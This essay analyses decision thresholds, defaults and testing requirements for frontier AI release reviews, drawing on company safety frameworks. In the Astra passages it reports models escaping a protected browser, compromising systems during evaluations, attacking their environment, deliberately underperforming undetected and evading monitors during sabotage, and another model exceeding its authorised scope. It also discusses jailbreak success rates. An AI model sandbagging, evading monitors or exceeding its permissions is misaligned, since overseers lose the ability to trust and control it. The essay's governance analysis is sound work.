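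The model that failed its test, at 27%, should now be blocked, because its expected loss is 37 if the review blocks it and 84 if it goes to a limited release without a verdict. A company that makes its default more permissive should also lower its block line. If it switched from holds to limited releases but kept the line at 80%, a model at 70% would stay in limited release at an expected loss of about 212, compared with 15 if it were blocked.

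The clearance line fell only slightly, from 1% to 0.7%, because u and s affect it in opposite directions. The table holds s at 5 and varies u.

| Cost of no verdict if unsafe (u) | Clearance line | Block line |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 82% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 31% |
| 300 | 0.7% | 13% |
| 600 | 1.2% | 7.0% |
| 900 | 4.8% | 4.8% |

Lowering s makes reviewers less willing to clear, since a safe model loses less by waiting. Raising u makes them more willing, because an unsafe model would do much of its harm anyway. At u = 900 the band disappears. In general it exists only if

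u/F + s/B < 1

which is also Pietraszek's condition. The first fraction is the harm that an unsafe model does without a verdict, as a share of the harm from clearing it. The second is the loss from leaving a safe model without a verdict, as a share of the loss from blocking it.

Hu shows that different loss tables can produce the same pair of lines. For example, the original table gives lines at 1% and 80%, but so does a table with F = 1000, B = 1207, u = 300 and s = 7.07. In the second table, a false block is worse than a false clearance. An outsider who knows only a developer's two lines can't tell which error the developer considers worse, so publishing the lines is no substitute for publishing the costs.

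### Capping false clearances instead

Hu observes that people may know roughly what errors cost in their field but generally don't know the cost of abstaining. In Pietraszek's simulations, the assumed cost of abstaining strongly affected how many cases the program left undecided. Reviewers who can't agree on W could instead cap the rate of false clearances and then leave as few models as possible without a verdict.

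One version caps the share of unsafe models that get cleared. It follows the reasoning of the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, which *Statistical Significance Revisited* (Machete, 2026) reviews. Reviewers fix the probability of clearing an unsafe model, then look for the test that makes failing to clear a safe one as rare as possible. The best rule clears a model when the likelihood ratio of its results is below a cut-off, which reviewers can find without a prior or a loss table.

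Another version caps the share of cleared models that are unsafe. It comes from selective classification, the study of programs that answer only some of the cases they are given. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) defines selective risk as the average loss on the cases a program answers, and coverage as the share of cases it answers. The aim is to answer as many cases as possible while keeping selective risk below a target.

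The two rates can differ widely. In the earlier example, 30% of unsafe models passed the test, but only 1.7% of the models that passed were unsafe. If 20% of submitted models were unsafe instead of 5%, the first rate would stay at 30%, but the second would rise to 7.7%. Machete criticizes some proposals for reforming significance tests for mixing up these two probabilities, so anyone announcing a "1% cap" on false clearances should state which one they mean.

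### The costs implied by a cap

Franc and colleagues prove that a cap on selective risk, the average loss over the cases a program answers, leads to the same kind of rule as explicit costs. The program answers when a case's expected loss is below a certain line, declines when it is above, and may have to decide at random when it is exactly on the line. Because the cap applies to the average, the line for individual models can be much more lenient than people expect.

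Suppose a review covers 100 models, each with a known probability of being unsafe. It could apply the 1% clearance line from the loss table to each model, or it could clear as many models as possible while keeping the expected share of unsafe models among those cleared at or below 1%.

| Number of models | Probability that each is unsafe | Cleared under a 1% line | Cleared under a 1% average cap |
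|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.2% | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 0.5% | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | 6% | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 20% | 0 | 0 |

Under the cap, reviewers clear 80 models, of which an expected 0.8, or exactly 1%, are unsafe. After the 70 safest models are cleared, the cap leaves room for ten of the twenty models that each have a 6% chance of being unsafe. The method, strictly applied, would choose those ten at random. Reviewers would probably not release a frontier model that way, but they could clear none of the twenty and still respect the cap.

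By clearing models with a 6% chance of being unsafe, the review acts as though W/F were 6%, making a false clearance only about 17 times as bad as no verdict. In the loss table, it is 100 times as bad. Nobody chose the figure of 17, which is one divided by the probability of being unsafe for the riskiest model that the review can clear under the cap. If the loss table is right, each of those ten clearances has an expected loss of 60, compared with 10 for a hold.

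An average cap is also easy to exploit. If developers submitted another 200 models at 0.2%, perhaps trivial updates to existing products, the same cap would permit all twenty models at 6% and five of the models at 20%, even though none of these riskier models had become safer.

The Neyman-Pearson cap avoids this problem, but its cut-off is a likelihood ratio, which doesn't change when the prior does. With a cut-off of 0.19 and a prior of 5%, the riskiest model that the review clears has about a 1% chance of being unsafe, so the implied cost of a false clearance is about 100 times that of no verdict. If the prior rises to 20%, the same cut-off clears models with up to a 4.5% chance of being unsafe, and the implied ratio falls to about 22. The review therefore clears riskier models when more of the submitted models are unsafe, even though its stated cap hasn't changed.

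### When a cap is the better choice

Even so, a cap can be better than the loss table when people can't agree on a prior. Machete considers the prior impossible to compute in practical situations, and a developer could easily start from 1% while its critics start from 30%. They might still agree that a review should clear no more than one in twenty unsafe models. A cap also suits a public promise, because a regulator can require a developer to meet it without first deciding what a week of delay is worth.

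Sometimes the main constraint is how many undecided cases can be handled. Pietraszek gives the example of human experts who handle whatever a program leaves unclassified. If 50 models a year came up for review and an outside laboratory could take ten for further study, reviewers could leave at most 20% without a verdict, and they would set the decision lines to minimise the loss from their decisions within that limit. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) uses two limits on abstention instead of cost figures.

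Some such limit is essential if a missing verdict is assigned no cost. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) had language models check scientific claims and allowed them to abstain. They assumed that wrongly supporting a claim costs more than wrongly refuting it, and that abstaining costs nothing. Putting W = 0 into the two-line rule gives a clearance line of 0% and a block line of 100%, so a reviewer would never decide without complete certainty. They avoid this by controlling coverage, and they report that abstaining on low-confidence answers substantially reduced errors at moderate coverage. This is useful for checking claims in bulk, where a person can look up the rest, but a developer with one model waiting for release can't assume that a missing verdict costs nothing.

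It seems best to use a cap as a public commitment and the loss table as a check on it. If the cap implies a ratio of F to W that nobody would defend, the developer should tighten the cap or explain why the costs are wrong. A separate clearance line for each model would prevent safe models from offsetting dangerous ones.

### If F is wrong by a factor of ten

Suppose reviewers use F = 1000 and a 1% clearance line, but a false clearance really costs 10,000. The line should have been 0.1%. A model just below 1% would be cleared at an expected loss of nearly 100, when giving no verdict would have cost 10, so the mistake can add as much as 90 units to the expected loss per model.

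Now suppose a false clearance really costs 100. The line should have been 10%, and reviewers are leaving some models without a verdict when they should clear them. The worst case is a model just above 1%, where clearing would have cost 1 instead of 10, so the mistake adds at most 9 units per model. The block line is 80% in both cases.

For the 100 models above, underestimating F by a factor of ten would add 1,300 units of expected loss, and overestimating it by the same factor would add 80. When F is uncertain, it is therefore usually safer to set it too high than too low. But the comparison depends on how many models lie between the right line and the wrong one, and a much higher W would increase the loss from leaving safe models without a verdict. Reviewers who can give probabilities for different values of F should use the average weighted by those probabilities. If F is equally likely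 to be 100, 1,000 or 10,000, the average is 3,700 and the clearance line is about 0.27%.

### If p is poorly known

A wrong p is as harmful at the clearance line as a wrong F, because the expected loss of clearing is p times F. If reviewers estimate p at 0.5% when the evidence supports 5%, they will clear a model thinking the expected loss is 5 when it is 50. Errors matter less at the block line. If reviewers block a model at an estimated 80% when the right figure is 50%, the expected loss is 25, compared with 10 for a hold.

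Reviewers don't need an exact p, however. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that under Chow's rule, once p is known to lie beyond a line, a more exact value doesn't change the decision. If reviewers can only place a model between 2% and 40%, the original lines already settle the verdict, and more work on the estimate is useful only if it might move the whole range across a line.

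When the range includes a line, the verdict depends on the average of the possible values, weighted by their probabilities, because expected losses are proportional to probabilities. For example, reviewers might think there is a 90% chance that the right figure is 0.1% and a 10% chance that their tests missed something and it is 12%. The average is about 1.3%, which is above the 1% clearance line, so they should not clear the model. A report that gave only the most likely value, 0.1%, would wrongly lead them to clear it.

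Some reviewers will want to lower the clearance line as a margin for error. If their estimates have tended to be three times too low, moving the line from 1% to 0.33% corrects for this. But they should correct for this only once. A team that triples p, triples F and then divides the line by three has made its review 27 times as strict, probably without intending to.

In other fields, engineers handle unreliable probability estimates by using past results to set decision lines. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that Chow's rule performs poorly when the estimated probabilities contain significant errors, and that separate thresholds for each category can help. Pietraszek's method chooses both thresholds from a ROC curve, which plots the positive cases a program catches against the negative ones it wrongly flags.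 He tested it on 15 public datasets with known answers for every case. Release reviews have no comparable record, since few frontier models have gone through them and a model that has caused no harm so far may still be unsafe.

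## What should follow when there is no verdict

With a clearance line of 1% and a block line of 80%, many reviews will end without a verdict. The developer then has a finished model and waiting customers, but nobody has shown whether the model is safe. The default rule determines who can use it in the meantime, so for doubtful models it may affect the public more than either line does.

### Four defaults and what they cost

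A developer can hold the model, release it to a limited group, release it widely with the safeguards that a dangerous model would need, or release it as planned. In the worked example, the loss from a hold is 10 whether the model is safe or unsafe, and the loss from a limited release is 5 if it is safe and 300 if it is unsafe. Suppose the stronger safeguards prevent 90% of the harm from an unsafe model, but cause a loss of 3 to users of a safe one through refusals and interruptions. These figures are as arbitrary as the others. The last two columns give the expected loss for the model that passed its test and for the one that failed.

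| Default | Cost if safe | Cost if unsafe | Expected loss at 1.7% | Expected loss at 27% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Limited release | 5 | 300 | 10.1 | 84 |
| Release with stronger safeguards | 3 | 100 | 4.7 | 29 |
| Release as planned | 0 | 1000 | 17 | 269 |

If a release goes ahead as planned when there is no verdict, the losses in both columns are the same as for a clearance, but nobody has had to justify clearing it.

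Stronger safeguards are the best default for the model at 1.7%, and a hold is best for the model at 27%. The two are equally good at about 7%. With these costs, reviewers should release a model as planned up to about 0.3%, add safeguards between 0.3% and 7%, hold the model between 7% and 80%, and block it above 80%. The clearance line has fallen from 1% to 0.3% because the alternative to clearing a model is now stronger safeguards, which cost less than a hold.

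All of this depends on how well the safeguards work. To be better than a hold, they need to prevent only about 60% of the harm for the model at 1.7%, but about 97% for the model at 27%. A developer with strong reasons to worry about a model therefore needs much better safeguards, and better evidence about them, than one with a slight doubt.

Refusal rates are a poor substitute for that evidence. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reports that its model Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who tried five times would have a 36% chance of succeeding at least once. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* gives an illustrative standard for a biology test that requires safe responses to at least 80% of requests, and to at least 40% when testers use typical attacks. At 40%, the same calculation gives an attacker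 a 99% chance of succeeding within five attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and one answer is seldom enough to cause a disaster. Developers also add other safeguards, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests and monitoring that finds abusive accounts. But a reviewer who entered a refusal rate in the table as the share of harm prevented would usually be too optimistic.

How much protection a limited release gives depends on who gets access. Meta distinguishes a "limited deployment" to vetted outsiders from a "controlled deployment" to a small percentage of ordinary users. A random 1% of users will include fewer attackers than the whole public, but one attacker is enough to cause some harms. Vetting can exclude most attackers, although it also excludes nearly everyone who would have benefited.

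An unsafe model may still cause harm during a hold. OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face's systems during a cyber evaluation, and OpenAI now counts unauthorised actions by a model as a danger during internal development as well as after release. If employees and automated systems keep using an unsafe model during a hold, the cost of the hold will be above 10, so the hold should come with limits on internal use.

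### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof lies with whichever side loses if the evidence stays weak. If the release is held, the developer has to show that the model is safe before selling access to it, whereas if the release goes ahead as planned, anyone who thinks the model is dangerous has to show that it is. Outsiders are badly placed to do this, because the developer controls their access to the model and its test results.

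The default also affects how well a developer tests. If models without a verdict go ahead as planned, a developer who wants to release benefits from a weak test, because it is unlikely to find grounds for a block. If those models stay on hold, the developer needs a test good enough to support a clearance. The table leaves out this advantage of holds because it treats the quality of the evidence as fixed.

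A developer that adopts stronger safeguards acts as though the model has the dangerous ability, so it doesn't have to settle whether the model does. It has to show that the safeguards work, and anyone who later wants to remove them has to show that they are unnecessary. In a limited release, the developer has to show that the model is safe before widening access, and critics who want to end the vetted users' access have to show that the model is dangerous.

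Companies also set defaults for much smaller decisions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes alerts from software that monitors models during training and testing. If staff can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, so it can't continue indefinitely while they discuss the alert. For released models, the default depends on whether a person is available to check. When the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but in the API the task stops.

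### When developers could not rule out a threshold

Anthropic had to choose a default for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Since October 2024, according to the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it had required "an affirmative case that models are sufficiently far from Capability Thresholds". It could not make that case for Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, although it had not established that the model would. Anthropic released Opus 4 with what it calls ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers against dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and tighter security for the model's weights. Version 3.0 of the policy commits the company to maintaining or improving these protections, which it had adopted as a precaution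 for Opus 4.

OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a system that browses websites and carries out tasks for a user. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as "High" in biology, the level at which its framework requires safeguards before release. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in June 2025, as its models approached that level, the company had already set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and work with outside experts.

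In February 2026, OpenAI treated a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. OpenAI says it released the model with additional safeguards and has strengthened them with each launch since. By August, it was describing a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as assessed at the High level.

In each of these cases, the developer had suitable safeguards ready and could release the model without settling the question. OpenAI did not have such safeguards ready for Astra. On 7 August 2026, after several days of internal evaluations and advice from experts, it announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

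OpenAI's 2025 framework requires the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards and security standards. OpenAI had not yet found that Astra was Critical, and it paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. It also added monitoring to all use of the model with tools.

These measures delayed training and used substantial computing power. OpenAI reported on 18 August that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run did not restart until 28 August. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Part of the pause was a response to the attack on Hugging Face, in which Astra was not involved, so the doubt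 about Astra accounts for only some of the delay and extra computing.

OpenAI reached a verdict on Astra's capabilities on 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it tested the model on 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it discovered and used two unreported flaws while working on them. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a protected browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

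By then, OpenAI had stronger safeguards. It cleared Astra for general use but restricted its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, combining a safeguarded release with a limited one. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got the model first, on 3 September, and paying ChatGPT customers were to follow within days. OpenAI warned that the extra checks might interrupt legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

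The evidence for the safeguards was mixed. In tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving their assigned task, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack 56% of the time and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When testers told it to, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected and could sometimes evade the company's monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI found Astra better behaved overall, but the monitors were one of the reasons for releasing it, and OpenAI ran most of the published tests itself.

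OpenAI handled Astra's successor differently. In late September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The tests had found a fault, so this was a block rather than a missing verdict. Mathur reported that Anthropic has since postponed its next model to January, but that delay began in training, before there was a finished model to review.

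### What the written frameworks provide

Version 2 of Meta's framework, from April 2026, has the clearest rule for unfinished evidence. A model first attempts simple hacking challenges, ten times each. If its success rate is below 75% in every category, Meta rates its cyber risk "moderate or lower". If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta runs more realistic tests. Until these are complete, the model is "provisionally rated 'high' risk", and Meta promises that "such deployment will not be implemented".

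This rule is a hold, but it applies to tests Meta has not finished, not to finished tests with an unclear result. Meta goes further on loss of control, its term for people losing the ability to direct or shut down an AI system. One of its criteria for concern is that a model can evade monitoring, or that "we cannot rule out the presence of such evasion capability with reasonable confidence". Its rules for chemical and biological risks contain nothing comparable. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the risk level. Either can ask for more testing, and the Chief AI Officer must approve deployment.

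Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets alert thresholds slightly below the capability levels that could lead to severe harm. When a model reaches one, Google assesses how close it is to the full level and prepares a response. For models that might escape human oversight, uncertainty is part of the definition of the relevant level, which a model reaches when, without additional safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

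Google accepts a model that has reached none of its framework's capability levels, and it accepts a model that has reached one only after judging the remaining risk acceptable. The framework doesn't otherwise state which rule applies when Google can't tell whether a model has reached a level. It does allow a small release to trusted testers before a full assessment, provided the risk would be acceptable "even if the model has reached" a level of concern. This condition is sensible for any limited release because it makes the developer plan for the possibility that the model is dangerous. The decision belongs to "the appropriate governance function", which the framework does not identify.

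OpenAI's 2025 framework lets its Safety Advisory Group respond to capability tests by finding that a model has crossed a threshold, finding that it hasn't, or recommending "deep dive research" if the group "needs additional evidence in order to make a recommendation". The framework doesn't specify what happens to the model during that research. If a model seems likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards "even if a formal capability determination has not yet been made", but this promise doesn't require it to hold the release.

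The advisory group also cannot hold back a model by failing to reach a conclusion. OpenAI's leadership can decide without it, since the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", and the board can reverse the leadership's decision. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called this framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, but by August it was planning to revise the framework.

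Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no explicit rule for inconclusive results. It recommends that every developer make "a strong argument" that its models will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely, which would put the burden of proof on developers. But Anthropic says of its industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For its own models, it promises to publish its reasoning about whether they have crossed a threshold and whether the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. If their case depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it.

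Among these frameworks, Meta's cyber rule is the easiest for an outsider to check, because it states both a trigger and a consequence. OpenAI acted more cautiously with Astra than its written rules required for a model whose status was uncertain. This is to its credit, but an outsider could not have predicted the decision from the framework and can't count on OpenAI to make the same decision next time.

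### When precaution replaces measurement

If a developer treats every model whose risk is unclear as dangerous, it no longer has to find out which ones are. In 2026, Anthropic still treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having capabilities relevant to known chemical and biological weapons, more than a year after it took the same precaution with Opus 4. Critics can reasonably object that it is much easier to show that a danger can't be ruled out than to establish what a model would enable a novice to do. A company can sound careful while avoiding the difficult and possibly embarrassing experiment needed to find that out.

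Without knowing how much a model adds to an attacker's abilities, a developer also can't tell whether safeguards that stop nine attackers in ten are sufficient. A model far above a threshold may need very different protection from one slightly above it, yet both get the same label. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the 2025 framework because, for safeguards against misuse, "it's very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". If neither the model's ability nor the required standard of protection is known, a safeguarded release is closer to a release as planned than it sounds.

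Unnecessary safeguards also harm users. The worked example counts this harm as 3 units for each safe model, so over ten safe models it totals 30, which is as bad as three separate holds. Researchers lose help with legitimate work, and the restrictions can last indefinitely because the developer never tests whether they are necessary.

Developers can reasonably answer that good measurement is slow. OpenAI counts biology laboratory studies among the resource-intensive work that follows its automated tests. When Anthropic relaxed its testing schedule in 2024, it wrote that assessing models every three months had forced its teams to prioritize frequent testing. It also warned that fixed tests can miss new risks or be stricter than the real danger justifies. If a study would take six months and suitable safeguards already exist, using them in the meantime seems better than withholding the model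 from everyone.

The objection is therefore strongest when the temporary measure has no end date. Astra is a partial counterexample, because OpenAI continued testing after its first announcement, replaced a benchmark it didn't trust, and reached a firm conclusion within a month. OpenAI had a strong incentive to keep testing, since the doubt was delaying an important product. Once a developer has released a model with safeguards, most of that incentive disappears. This kind of default should include a commitment to run the missing study and a date for publishing the result.

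### Loosening the rules later

A strict default gives little protection if the developer can change it when it becomes inconvenient. Meta's 2025 framework prescribed "Stop" for a model at the critical risk level and "Do not release" for one at the high level. Version 2 changed these to "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations". It also made the levels easier to reach by changing the main test from whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe to whether it would "substantially contribute to" one. More models will therefore probably count as risky, but the consequences will be milder. Meta says it considers benefits alongside risks because it wants safeguards that do not also eliminate the good a model could do.

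Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI narrowed its framework in April 2025 and stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI's reasons were that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm (death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) and that many of the problems needed a response from society as a whole. It kept its rules against political manipulation but moved them outside the framework. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as a "sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". The essay *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* accepts that society must deal with many forms of persuasion, but argues that the most extreme abilities in the original framework would overwhelm any such response, and that a developer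 should track risks long before they become problems.

Anthropic's change affects holds most directly. Its 2024 policy kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. In version 3.0, Anthropic explains that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen". It now promises to delay a highly capable model mainly in two cases, when it has a clear lead and when all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures. The first promise lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. A hold could therefore end because a competitor caught up, even if nobody had learned anything new about the model.

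The argument about competitors has some merit. Suppose that a similar model with weak safeguards is already available, and that attackers could use it to do 80% of the harm they would do with the new one. Releasing the new model adds only the other 20%, so F falls from 1,000 to 200. The clearance line under a hold then rises from 1% to 5%, and the review would clear the model at 1.7%. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one effectively sets the standard for all of them.

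OpenAI limits this effect by allowing itself to relax its safeguards in response to a competitor only if the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, it announces the change, and its safeguards remain more protective than the competitor's. Google also takes other companies' models into account. It may adjust an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if it judges the model still far from the dangerous level. Google could use such an adjustment to correct a badly chosen threshold or to avoid acting on an unwelcome result, and an outsider would have trouble telling which.

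Developers need to revise their rules because tests improve and early thresholds may turn out to be wrong, but it is dangerous to revise them for a model already under review. Anthropic promises to publish changes "prior to or on" the day they take effect, so a looser rule could appear on the day of a release. A simple safeguard would be to apply stricter rules immediately and looser ones only to models whose review begins after those rules are published.

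Before testing starts, the same document should set the default, the evidence that would end it and a deadline for the next decision. At the deadline, the reviewers would have to clear the model, block it or publish their reasons for continuing the default. They should also update their estimate of the default's downsides, which grow with time.

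## How much testing a clearance needs and when to stop

Before setting a deadline, reviewers should check whether their planned tests could justify a clearance if every result is clean. This depends on the prior, each test's detection rate q1 (how often it flags unsafe models), and its false-alarm rate q0 (how often it flags safe ones).

Suppose each audit flags 70% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, like the test in the earlier example. A clean audit multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by

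(1 − q1)/(1 − q0) = 0.3/0.9 = 1/3

Each further clean audit divides the odds by three again, provided the audits are independent.

| Clean audits | From a prior of 5% | From a prior of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 0.9% |

If a model is cleared once its probability of being unsafe falls below 1%, a model that starts at 5% needs two clean audits and one that starts at 20% needs three. A failed audit multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by seven, which cancels nearly two clean audits, so a model that starts at 5% and fails once needs four clean audits to be cleared. Many safe models will need extra audits, since 19% of them would fail at least one of two.

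Audits are independent in this sense if an unsafe model that passes one is no more likely than other unsafe models to pass the next, and likewise for safe models. Two audits by the same team with the same tools rarely meet this condition. Suppose that 80% of the unsafe models that pass the first audit would also pass the second, because the auditors overlook the same things both times. The second clean result then multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, and p falls only from 1.7% to 1.5%, which is still too high to clear the model.

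### How many prompts a clean run needs

Many published safety tests use a fixed list of harmful requests instead of a few long audits. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how long such a list must be. Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its faults, and the harm rate, h, is the share of prompts that get a harmful response. Kaur compares an unsafe model with an acceptable one that has half its harm rate. If n independent prompts produce no harmful response, the likelihood ratio is

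[(1 − h)/(1 − h/2)]ⁿ

For small h this is close to e^(−nh/2), so a harm that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many prompts.

The costs and the prior determine how low the ratio must be. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay. Releasing the model is the better choice when the odds that it is unsafe are at most 1/L, so a clean run justifies release if its likelihood ratio is at most

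1/(L × prior odds)

If an unsafe release is a hundred times as bad as a delay and the prior odds are even, the ratio must be 0.01 or less. The middle column below gives Kaur's results for this case. The last column uses the same formula for the worked example, with L = F/W = 100 and a prior of 5%. There, a ratio of 0.19 or less is enough.

| Harm rate of an unsafe model | Clean prompts needed from even odds | Clean prompts needed from a 5% prior |
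|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 915 | about 330 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,204 | about 3,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,097 | about 33,000 |

Kaur's rule compares only release and delay, so a reviewer who can also end without a verdict has to decide what "delay" means. If it means a hold, L is F/W and the rule nearly reproduces the 1% clearance line. If it means a false block, L is F/B, or 20, and from a 5% prior the required ratio is 0.95. Eleven clean prompts would then be enough at a harm rate of 1 in 100. That calculation is correct for a reviewer who must either clear or block, but it would be a poor reason to clear a model that the reviewer could hold instead.

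Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and builds on a 1983 result about what to conclude when a study observes no events. The harm rates are assumptions, because published estimates for frontier models are sparse. If an acceptable model were defined as one that never gives a harmful response, the test would need 459 prompts instead of 915. The table is therefore most useful for planning, because a developer can state how rare a harm it wants to detect and see whether its test is anywhere near large enough.

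### What a clean run can hide

An unsafe model can pass a long list of prompts by luck. If its harm rate is h, the chance that it gives no harmful response to n independent prompts is (1 − h)ⁿ. For AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 prompts, Kaur puts this chance at 0.5% if the harm rate is 1 in 100, 59% if it is 1 in 1,000 and 95% if it is 1 in 10,000. Keeping the chance below 5% takes 299 prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 100 and nearly 30,000 at 1 in 10,000.

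The probability that a model with a clean run is unsafe depends on the prior as well as on these figures. But a clean run gives an upper limit on the harm rate without a prior. After 520 prompts with no harmful response, a tester can be 95% confident that the rate on prompts of that sort is below 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. This limit is much more informative than "we observed no harmful outputs", though it may be less comforting. At the limit, a million similar requests would produce about 5,700 harmful responses.

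When a harm is common, a single harmful response can even be evidence that a model is acceptable. If an unsafe model responds harmfully to 1 in 100 prompts and an acceptable one about half as often, 520 prompts should produce about five harmful responses from the unsafe model and two or three from the acceptable one. Seeing only one therefore divides the odds that the model is unsafe by about seven. This reasoning fails if reviewers want to know whether a model can do something at all. A working recipe for a nerve agent that testers can reproduce shows that the model can provide one, even if its other 519 answers are harmless. Kaur also distinguishes how often a model causes harm from whether it is capable of it.

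Prompt lists are impractical for testing the rarest harms. Kaur takes 100,000 independent prompts as an upper limit on feasible testing. If the harm rate is below about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 prompts with no harmful response would not halve the odds that the model is unsafe. Kaur concludes that developers should then look for other evidence instead of using a longer list.

### Prompts that repeat one another

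A list of 915 prompts may contain much less evidence than 915 independent ones. Test designers often write many versions of one request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the next. Statisticians estimate the loss with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ measures how similar the results are within it. With families of 25 and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The 915 prompts are then worth about 270 independent ones, and a tester would need about 3,100 to make up the difference. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends a statistical model of the dependence where it matters.

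The same problem arises when testers sample several answers to each prompt. Kaur cites the Claude 2 model card, in which Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and reported only how many prompts had failed. Readers can estimate how many prompts would produce a harmful response, but not how often a user would receive one.

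### Why an attack success rate is not enough

Developers often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that get a harmful response. To weigh a clean result, a reviewer also needs to know how often the attack works on acceptable models. If it works on 90% of unsafe models and 90% of acceptable ones, it is equally likely to fail against a new model of either kind. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the clean result doesn't help the reviewer tell which kind the model is.

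Kaur compares three invented procedures to show how much the false-alarm rate matters. Each "campaign" is an expert's complete attempt to break the model.

| Procedure | Detection rate (q1) | False-alarm rate (q0) | Likelihood ratio if all are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| One campaign | 90% | 10% | 0.11 |
| Five campaigns | 90% | 85% | 0.13 |
| Five campaigns | 90% | 90% | 1 |

One campaign that separates safe from unsafe models well gives slightly better evidence than five that hardly separate them. It gives as much evidence as two of the audits above, or as about 4,400 prompts from a fixed list at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. So hiring a skilled attacker may be cheaper than writing thousands more prompts.

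A campaign is one trial, however many messages it includes, because the expert bases each message on the last reply, so the messages are not independent tests. A second trial requires a different expert to start again without seeing the first one's work. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the method in their own favour by counting messages as separate trials.

The success rate also depends on who or what marks the answers. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an experiment where a model answered each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, and the attack on a request counted as successful if at least one of the 100 answers was marked as a success. A method that looked for standard refusal phrases gave a success rate of 100%, since every request had at least one answer without such a phrase. Two other automatic methods gave 80% and 50%, and manual inspection gave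 about 42%. Incoherent answers account for some of the difference, because an answer can contain no refusal and still be useless to an attacker. A reviewer who sees only the 100% figure could reach a very different conclusion about the model from one who sees only the 50% figure.

### Testing until the evidence reaches a line

Reviewers don't have to decide on the number of audits in advance. Abraham Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) describes a method in which the tester updates the combined likelihood ratio after each observation and continues until it reaches one of two boundaries. In a release review, the tester would accept that the model is safe if the ratio reaches the lower boundary, and that it is unsafe if the ratio reaches the upper one.

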